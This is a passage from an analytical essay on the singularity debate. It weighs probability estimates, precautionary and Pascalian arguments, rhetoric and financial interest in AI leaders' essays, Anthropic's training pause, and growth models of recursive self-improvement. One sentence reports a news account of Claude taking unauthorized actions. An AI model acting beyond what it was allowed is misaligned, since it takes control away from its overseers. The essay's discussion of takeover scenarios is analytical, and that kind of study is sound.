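| Moderate skeptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Someone in between might give the three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.24. She thinks every step is at least as likely as not, but she should still bet three to one against the singularity. By the rules of the fideism chapter, her third premise is counterbalanced, so she would be a fideist if she believed in the singularity, but giving it a probability of 24 percent isn't belief in that sense.

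The method also shows how much the last few years should have changed people's minds. If we now treat human-level AI as settled and set p(A) to 1, her figure rises from 24 percent to only 30, and the extreme enthusiast's from 73 to 81. The extreme skeptic's rises tenfold but is still small, going from 0.2 percent to 2. Progress so far therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because most of the remaining disagreement is about self-improvement and its effects.

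Nielsen's limits deserve some suspicion because they largely determine his result. He says that a probability much below 0.1 would require deep insight into why self-improvement is impossible. But a claim can be improbable just because it is specific, like the astrologer's detailed predictions, and "rapidly and repeatedly" is fairly specific. Multiplying probabilities can also make the forecast look too unlikely. A critic who divides it into ten steps and gives each a generous-looking 0.8 ends up at 11 percent, which is legitimate only if the later figures are conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, if machines had already passed the best human researchers and then improved themselves once, a second improvement would look much more likely than it does today.

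### Burden of proof, precaution and Pascal's wager

Many skeptics would rather not give a number. They say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, and that advocates haven't supplied any. The maxim is sound if "extraordinary" means improbable at the outset, but it gives no way to identify which claims are extraordinary, and the three premises are no longer equally so. It now takes no special evidence to believe that machines can converse and write programs, but it is still extraordinary to claim that each generation of machines will produce a much better one through dozens of generations.

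Chalmers places a burden of argument on both sides. Opponents should say where they think the case for a singularity fails, whether in diminishing returns, in abilities that don't improve together, or in people's unwillingness to continue. Proponents have to argue that none of these obstacles will stop the process. By his count, only three of the seven outright skeptics who replied to him, including Bringsjord, engaged with his premises in detail.

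Advocates often answer that we don't need to believe in a danger to prepare for it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 10,000, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 0.1 percent, so someone who is 99 percent sure that nothing will happen should still pay for it. Chalmers similarly argues that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century justifies having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Kelly accepts the principle within limits: he supports a foundation concerned with asteroid strikes, but he wouldn't plan cities around them.

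The usual objection is that this repeats Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, so it is rational to bet on God at any nonzero probability. Infinite stakes make evidence irrelevant, which is why Bringsjord and his co-authors mention the wager as a way that weighing costs and benefits can push someone into fideism. Large finite stakes cause similar trouble. An advocate who counts ten thousand trillion possible future people can multiply them by a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all and get ten million expected lives saved, enough to outweigh almost any present concern.

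Pascal's critics replied that a different god might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward, and the argument for precautions against AI has a similar problem. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among its dangers. Multiplying the probability of an outcome by its stakes can therefore be used to justify either stopping AI or hurrying it, whatever the sacrifice, and only evidence about which outcome is more likely can settle the choice.

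Chalmers's proposal for a hundred thinkers is very different from Pascal's wager. One percent is not a vanishingly small probability, the cost is modest, and nobody has to believe anything. We can test whether a bolder proposal is too close to Pascal's wager by cutting the probability a thousandfold. In the example above, a fall from 1 percent to 0.001 percent turns a good precaution into a waste of money. If an advocate would demand the same sacrifice at either figure, the demand does not depend on evidence. Halting AI research worldwide would cost vastly more than a hundred salaries, as would putting a country's savings into speeding it up, so people who propose either one need a probability they can defend.

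## How rhetoric and self-interest can take the place of argument

An advocate without a defensible probability can still persuade people through rhetoric. Rhetoric is a normal part of arguing, and a good metaphor can make a sound argument easier to follow. It becomes a problem when listeners accept a claim because of its wording, without being given a reason to believe it. Advocates and critics of the singularity both rely on wording in this way, and many on each side also stand to gain from being believed.

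### Four operations in two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival AI companies published in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is about ten times as long. Both men wrote for general readers on their personal websites. Barkett chose essays of the same kind and nearly the same date because competitors have a reason to sound different, so anything they share needs explaining. Barkett read both closely and found four "rhetorical operations" that they share.

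One rhetorical technique is to disclaim prophecy while making prophetic predictions. Amodei says he is put off by people who talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could cure most infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. The disclaimer encourages readers to think these predictions are more sober than other people's, but gives them no reason to. Barkett distinguishes this from ordinary hedging, which narrows the claims that follow. The evidence that Altman does the same is much weaker, so the supposedly shared pattern comes mostly from Amodei's essay. Altman concedes in one sentence that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but doesn't disclaim prophecy.

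Both men also present AGI as history's next step. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age" as though that age were a given. He doesn't show that another age comes next or that we are about to reach it. Amodei writes that AI can bring the rule of law and democracy sooner because that is "where humanity was already headed". This doesn't support the claim that AI will help democracies more than it helps governments that spy on their citizens. He used similar language in a later essay, outside Barkett's sample, where he called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay, he criticized other people's warnings as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

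The third operation Barkett describes is absorbing objections. Altman raises the loss of jobs and answers, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, but he hasn't shown that people who lose their jobs to AI will find good new ones, or how long it will take them. Barkett makes the same complaint about Amodei, who lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the slowness of the physical world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, human institutions and the laws of physics. This complaint seems too harsh, because the list is a serious answer to Kelly's objection that thinking alone doesn't cure diseases. But Barkett is right that the list doesn't lead to a particular number, and Amodei's figures for the speed-up of research run from "at least 10x" to "maybe 1000x".

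Finally, each essay implies that the author's company is indispensable. Neither man mentions competitors, investors or revenue. Amodei ends by saying that "we" can play a small role in making the good future real, which could mean humanity, AI researchers or Anthropic. He offers no argument that the good future requires his company, or any private company.

Barkett acknowledges that the study covers only two texts, and that close reading can show how an essay tries to persuade but not whether anyone believes it. Barkett alone also chose the essays, named the rhetorical operations and identified them, with no comparison group of essays by people with nothing to sell. Barkett concludes that leaders in this position are partly compelled to write this way, but two cases aren't enough to distinguish compulsion from imitation or a shared taste in prose. A stronger test would have several readers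 look for the operations in unsigned essays by executives, academics and critics, then compare how often they appeared in each group's essays.

### Horizons, conditionals and vivid stories

Early in 2025 Elon Musk said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". Altman wrote that June that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Klainerman (2026) quotes both men in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and asks what they could mean. Nothing returns from inside a black hole, so the metaphor suggests that nobody can now stop the process. But it provides no evidence for this, and training an AI model still takes chips, electricity and staff, any of which people could withhold.

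The metaphor also makes the claim harder to check. A traveller who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing at that moment, so someone who says we have crossed one need not point to anything that has changed. The metaphor is hard to reconcile with Altman's description in 2026 of a continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, because an event horizon is such a point. The other half of his sentence, that the takeoff has started, is more useful because we can test it by measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development.

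The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a different device in his 2007 essay *If and Then*, about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins by saying that if engineers can one day do X, we will face problem Y. The discussion then turns to Y, which seems urgent. By the end, writer and readers treat X as a fact, although nobody has argued for it.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the resulting deaths would be "a form of murder". His claim rests on an unstated assumption that AI developed at full speed would find cures that a slower programme would find too late. This may be true, but calling the deaths "murder" treats cures that nobody has found as though they already existed and someone were withholding them.

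Pessimists can make the same mistake by describing at length how a hostile superintelligence would defeat us, until readers take for granted that it will exist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) avoid this by dividing the case for AI as a threat into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A reader who accepts the second premise still has to decide whether the first is true.

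Vivid detail can make a forecast seem more probable even though it makes the forecast less probable. In 1982 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combined forecast a better story.

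Precise details can make a story more convincing even though they make it less probable. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) quotes a line from the film *Terminator 2* in which the computer Skynet "becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time, August 29th". Serious scenarios carry the same risk. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff month by month, and the whole story has to be less probable than any one event in it. Unlike the film, though, a serious scenario with dates commits its authors to predictions that other people can check.

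Agar and Vilaça call superintelligence a "charismatic" extinction threat. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes followers credit a leader with exceptional powers, and conservationists use it for animals that attract more than their share of concern. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which people care a great deal about, and climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat, which people care very little about. They borrow the idea of a "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber, and fear that people who worry about Skynet will worry less about the climate.

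They also distinguish between worrying more about a danger because of new evidence and worrying more because of something else, such as a film. The television drama *The Last of Us* got viewers asking whether a fungus could wipe out humanity, although no known species in the fungus's genus infects mammals. This distinction is useful for any advocate whose listeners think of Skynet.

Agar and Vilaça decline to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is, but they go on to say that we tend to worry too much about it. Nobody can tell whether people worry too much without some idea of how much worry is warranted. A film could also bring a neglected danger closer to the attention it deserves, as they accept *The Day After Tomorrow* did for climate change. And films may make people worry less, because a warning that sounds like a film is easy to dismiss. Amodei avoids what he calls "sci-fi baggage"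 partly for this reason.

### The critics' devices

Critics also use substitutes for argument, most commonly ridicule. Klainerman, a mathematician, writes that people in AI treat superintelligence partly as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". The joke suggests that they don't mean their warnings and that the danger isn't real, but it supports neither claim. It draws on the fact that some signatories of the 2023 extinction statement run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. That is odd, but people sometimes build things they consider dangerous.

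Klainerman also makes a real argument about AI, to which the joke adds nothing. He accepts that current systems can improve parts of how they learn, such as their own software or the algorithms used in training. He compares these parts to the components of a living cell, many of which chemists can now make, although nobody has assembled them into a cell that sustains itself. He thinks nobody has assembled the components of self-improvement either. One can dispute the analogy, since software engineers can copy and test their components much faster than chemists can.

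"Cult" is another such device when a critic uses it in place of an argument. At best, Maréchal's phrase "cult of AI" describes how some believers think and behave. It doesn't support the conclusion listeners are most likely to draw, that the predicted machines won't arrive. Advocates use similar labels. Fisher and Severini record that Andreessen dismissed people who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists".

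A critic can also quote only the weakest advocate. Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates talk of AGI in "quasi-divine terms" with Kurzweil's prediction that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil did write this, but a reader who finds the figure absurd has learned nothing about whether AI can automate AI research. Chalmers's numbered premises would have been harder to rebut. Advocates do the same when they answer only the critic who says that machines can't really think.

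Critics are partly responsible for this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the skeptical position rigorously, so it reconstructs three common arguments before evaluating them. One is the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

Critics can also present an open question as a fact, much as Nordmann described. Early in his paper, Belsunces Gonçalves says that the feasibility of AGI is strongly disputed, and he cites researchers who think that language models already have general intelligence. Later he calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He offers no argument in between that would settle the dispute.

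### Restating a passage as premises

Readers can use the same test for all these devices. They list the passage's conclusion and the claims that support it, in the plainest words its author would accept, leaving out metaphors, jokes and remarks about people's motives unless these support something. They then add, in brackets, any unstated claims the conclusion needs, and ask what evidence would count against each line.

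Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but very slow tree-like creature, to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down. Amodei compares Treebeard to our political institutions and says that AI is advancing "at a lightning pace". His opening can be restated like this:

1. Four years ago, AI models could barely write a coherent line of code.
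2. They now write most of the code at major AI companies.
3. They have made similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics and other fields.
4. [AI will keep improving at about this rate.]
5. [Governments cannot respond at that rate unless they change how they work.]
6. So political institutions, as they now are, will respond to AI too late.

The premises leave out Treebeard because he illustrates the fifth without supporting it. In Tolkien's story, his people act in time and win. Much of the argument remains without him. The second premise is a claim about the present that outsiders could check if companies opened their records. The first is an exaggeration, since the programming assistant GitHub Copilot was already writing short functions in 2021. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth and fifth premises, and the passage gives no separate evidence for either. A critic might accept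 all the facts and still reply that governments have acted quickly before, for example in a pandemic. The passage also doesn't establish a rapid takeoff, since a legislature can be too slow even for ordinary technology.

A critic's passage can go through the same test. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines two works that forecast disaster, *AI 2027* and a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He writes that sixty years after "Good's speculation", nobody has observed the things that the forecast requires, and that the forecast works mainly as "an ideological distraction" from the growing power of technology companies. Restated, his summary contains two arguments:

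1. The forecast requires sustained recursive self-improvement, machines with strategic awareness of their own, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix.
2. Nobody had observed any of these by the end of 2025.
3. [If they were coming within a decade, we would have observed them by then.]
4. So the forecast is probably wrong.
5. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the power of technology companies.
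6. [This effect is the main reason why people keep talking about extinction.]
7. So the forecast works mainly as a distraction.

The word "speculation" no longer appears, nor does any suggestion that sixty years is a long time to wait for a machine that, for most of that time, nobody knew how to build. The second premise is a factual claim that later evidence can overturn. The third is doubtful, at least for lethal misalignment, because nobody would survive the full form to report it. But El Louadi could fairly ask for examples of milder forms of all three, and the forecast would be weaker if nobody could find any.

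The second argument doesn't depend on the first, since a true warning can be distracting too. Its fifth premise can be tested experimentally. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had people read about AI as a threat to human existence. The readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against El Louadi's premise and Agar and Vilaça's idea of a finite pool of worry, although reading one text influences people much less than years of headlines.

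An unfriendly reader can skew the test by putting a silly premise in the brackets, so the author should be able to recognize every line. The test also covers only the passage, and a writer may state a premise there without support and defend it twenty pages later.

### What hundreds of arguments have in common

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to apply a similar procedure to 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They also filled in premises that a speaker's argument needed but left unstated.

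Of the 1,943 conclusions identified, 76 percent rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their claims about causes and about two-fifths of their definitions and value judgments. Because this habit was general, a missing premise is weak evidence of bad faith. People leave out what seems obvious to them, though it may not be obvious to others.

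The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the point where the reasoning in each pair first diverged. For each type of premise, they compared its share of these root disagreements with its share of all the premises the two speakers used.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
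| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides spent the most time on facts but disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. For example, LeCun argues that dangerous AI systems will meet good ones that are just as capable, because every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures and advances in AI spread quickly through the industry. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require enormously complex software that never has a bug, and that humanity gets no second chance after an extinction. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

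This is more encouraging than Fisher and Severini's view that science cannot settle the main disagreements, because evidence can bear on causes and forecasts. But Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of one podcast, and most of the pairs they compared had never debated each other. They also assumed that every speaker was trying to be coherent, so their models may have produced better arguments than some guests had. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, which is good evidence that the models captured the guests' reasoning accurately, but no one checked whether the premises were true.

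### How promises attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect its development. As Barkett summarizes their work, a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. They also make it harder to abandon. Suppose a founder raises money by promising AGI within ten years and spends it on chips and on researchers, who accept part of their pay in shares. If the founder later decides that AGI is fifty years away, saying so will lower the company's value and may drive those researchers to a competitor, so it is easier to repeat the promise with a later date.

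According to Belsunces Gonçalves, Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. He calls the pattern "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, deep hype rests on promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Hardly anyone can show that such a promise has failed, so the money and attention keep coming.

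Vague definitions and dates can help rhetoric take the place of argument. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had earned at least $100 billion in profits, though profit is an odd measure of intelligence. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could mean about five and a half years (two thousand days) or nearly twenty-five (nine thousand).

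Some people in the industry are more specific. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, and in 2025 his colleague Demis Hassabis said it would begin to arrive in 2030. Anyone can check these forecasts soon if the forecasters say what they will count as AGI. Self-serving and exaggerated promises can also come partly true. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often continues "without delivering tangible progress", but this no longer describes AI very well. In September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

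Belief in a race can also help start one. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that expects a rival to build AGI soon has a reason to hurry. The rival sees this and hurries too, and each can then point to the other as proof that stopping would be useless. Governments can join in for the same reason. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, supporters of the $500 billion Stargate project, which President Trump endorsed, justify it by the need to stay competitive.

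This makes a forecast of AGI different from an astronomer's forecast of a comet, which will not arrive earlier because people expect it. But belief can affect only how hard people try. If each improvement in AI turns out to be much harder than the last, a race will use up the money sooner without producing a takeoff. Part of the apparent inevitability comes from people's expectations, so people can also reduce it, for example by agreeing on limits that each side can verify.

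### What an interest can discredit

Most people in this dispute have something to gain. Executives sell AI and need investors. Andreessen accuses some executives of warning about AI so that regulation will shut out new competitors, and he invests in those competitors. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that mathematicians will remain necessary.

A financial interest can weaken testimony, though it doesn't make a claim false, any more than wishing the claim were true does. If Altman says he is confident because of what he has seen inside OpenAI, we depend on his honesty and on his choice of what to mention, and he has a reason to sound confident whatever he has seen. Financial interest also affects which measurements a company publishes, since results that make a product look bad are easy to withhold. This is a reason to be cautious about companies' own figures on how much research their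 AI does, and to prefer measurements by outsiders.

A speaker's self-interest doesn't discredit a result that other people can check, such as a proof, or an argument whose premises are public, because we can examine these without trusting the speaker. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest is more believable, as when a company that sells AI reports that its model is worse at something than people think.

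Barkett accepts the obvious commercial reading of the two essays, in which talk of inevitability supports the companies' valuations and humanitarian language keeps regulators friendly. But Barkett finds this reading incomplete, because the essays also help their writers become the people the public trusts to speak about the future. This would explain why even a sincere executive might write like a prophet, and sincerity is harder to detect than a financial stake.

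### Amodei's delay

Actions can be better evidence of sincerity than essays if they require a sacrifice. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

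Anthropic had taken costly steps before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after Claude took unauthorized actions.

On a cynical reading, warnings and pauses are also advertisements, because a company that says its next model needs special precautions is telling customers that the model will be very powerful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

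An action is evidence of a belief to the extent that someone without the belief would have been unwilling to take it. By this standard the delay is moderate evidence. Six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals use the time to catch up, but an executive who expected no takeoff might still want to protect valuable weights from thieves and reassure customers after a bad year. The rise in the share price suggests investors didn't consider the delay very expensive. It doesn't show that Amodei ordered the delay to raise the price, since he couldn't be sure how investors would react, and shares move for many reasons.

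His proposals for regulation are harder to explain as advertising. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants mandatory testing, independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves as well. Andreessen would call this an attempt to form a cartel, and he would have a point about the testing, because a large company can afford it more easily than a new one. But limits on capability would affect the most advanced developers first, including Anthropic.

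Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. This implies that responsible companies like his have to carry on, an implication Barkett would recognize. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but outsiders have no way to check when the company has reached that belief.

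Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised the problem of verification in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies' case-by-case decisions. Verification would also make a delay better evidence of sincerity. Outsiders can't easily tell how far a postponed training run has set a company back, or whether the run would have been ready to start on time. A company that named in advance its conditions for stopping, and let independent inspectors decide when it had met them, would find it much harder to pause only when pausing was convenient.

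Even a large sacrifice shows only what someone believes. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they were sure that Christ would return that October. Amodei may be equally sincere, but the case for a rapid takeoff would still need premises that other people can test.

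## What a case for rapid takeoff must show: the growth equations

The most popular attempt to supply such premises is a curve in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. By his figures, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each technology levelled off in an S-curve, but the series as a whole kept accelerating, as his law requires.

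Kurzweil also proposed a mechanism in which the power of computers depends on how much people know about building them, and that knowledge grows faster when computers are more powerful. If both relations are simple proportions, computing power grows exponentially. His data showed even faster growth, so he added spending on computers that itself grows exponentially. This gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. The formula he printed as the solution grows more slowly, as an exponential of time squared, but his equations do lead to a double exponential. The extra acceleration therefore comes from rising budgets, which he assumes. Neither curve ever reaches infinity, and Kurzweil says that growth rates stay finite.

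### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that natural growth never stays exponential. He relies on the logistic equation, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field and epidemiologists for the spread of a disease:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

X is the quantity that grows, *a* is its initial growth rate and M is its ceiling. While X is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Modis accepts that one technology can take over from another, but he argues that their small S-curves together form one large S-curve, which levels off too.

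Exponential growth and growth toward a ceiling look the same until late in the process. Suppose a quantity starts near 1 and has grown to 10. It is about 1 percent below the matching exponential if its ceiling is 1,000, and about 0.001 percent below if its ceiling is a million. No realistic data could separate these cases, even though their final levels differ by a factor of a thousand.

Modis tries to get around this by arguing that a trend seriously affects society only after covering about a tenth of its range, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its final height may still be eaten by a rabbit. From this and three examples he concludes that the ceiling is at most about 14 times the level at which people begin to notice the trend. But that is a rule of thumb about seedlings, oil, transistors and population, and AI could transform society at a thousandth of its ceiling. Oil is also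 an awkward example, because new drilling methods have since lifted American production above its 1970 peak, much as Kurzweil would expect when one method replaces another.

Population forecasts show how much a fitted growth curve depends on the choice of data. Modis gets a ceiling of roughly 9 billion people when he fits data starting in 1900 or later, and 1.75 trillion when he fits data going back to the time of Christ. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes a third curve, published by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, that reached an infinite population in 2026.

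Kurzweil's data have the same limitation. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the exponential trend became clearer as he added more points. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but extra points from the past can't show where the limit to growth is.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) fits his S-curve to 14 milestones from the taming of fire to AI. He treats all of them as equally important, so he assigns a milestone a bigger jump in complexity the sooner the next one follows. He concludes that AI is near the peak and that change will soon slow down. The fit is close, but the last gap on his list, the 28 years between the internet and AI, is the shortest, so the slowdown he predicts lies entirely in the part of the curve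 that has no data yet. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that one can read milestones like these either as the first half of an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

Modis has one piece of evidence against the exponential curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that the curve implied great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none appeared. His own curve put the next milestone around 2033. He now dates the AI milestone to 2023, so his curve was off by about ten years.

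To tell a trend that will bend soon from one that won't, we need to know what drives it.

### The feedback equation

The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on the level that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = *k*A^*r*, A measures AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, *k* sets the pace, and *r* sets the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, and the vertical line the curve approaches is an asymptote.

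Here is what happens if A starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |

With *r* at 1.2, A passes 300 million about five weeks before the asymptote at year five. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the model must have stopped applying by then. At the end of the first year, however, the three columns are so close that they could hardly be distinguished by a rough measurement.

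How rapid a takeoff is depends on *k* as well as on the exponent *r*. With *r* at 1.2 and *k* at 0.01, growth is explosive, but the asymptote is 500 years away. With *r* at 0.8 and *k* at 10, growth isn't explosive and its percentage rate keeps falling, yet A rises 243-fold in the first year. Whether there will be an explosion therefore doesn't settle how fast AI will improve, though people often argue as if it did.

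Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how *r* follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that a hundred times the research effort speeds up progress about thirtyfold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the number of researchers had too.

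Now suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do. A now measures its efficiency, meaning how much research each unit of computing power yields. With a fixed amount of computing power C, doubling efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is the feedback equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. So *r* exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2. If the values are swapped, *r* is 0.8.

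Ord calls this version a labour explosion because the machines become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. That is fair once AI can replace human researchers in every part of their work. Until then, progress can be limited by how fast people do the remaining parts.

### Rounds that take time

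Ord has two main results, and both make a singularity harder to get. The first is that growth can outrun every exponential without ever having a vertical asymptote. An example is dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but stays finite at every date. With the equation dA/dt = kA^r, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Someone who chooses that equation for convenience has therefore ruled out faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite.

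Ord's other result concerns how long self-improvement takes. An AI system helps design a better training method, engineers use that method to train a new model, and only then can the new model start on the next design. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the steps are.

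Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles in each round. If every round takes six months, capability is 4 after one year and 16 after two, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose each round takes half as long as the one before, lasting 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on. These times add up to 12 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into a year, with a singularity at the end of it. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years and the singularity comes after four.

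Finally, suppose the rounds shorten in the same way but none can take less than a month. They then last 6, 3 and 1.5 months, followed by 1 month each. Capability reaches 16 within the first year and 65,536 by the end of the second. There is no longer a singularity, but capability still grows about four-thousandfold every year, so the difference would matter little to someone living through it.

To produce a singularity, the rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on (six months divided by the number of the round) don't shorten fast enough, because their total grows without limit. If the total is finite, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and adding 1 to capability each round is enough. Even enormous improvements don't produce a singularity if the rounds don't shorten fast enough. For example, a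 capability that starts at 2 and squares itself every six months never reaches one, although it grows to 65,536 in two years and eventually exceeds any exponential.

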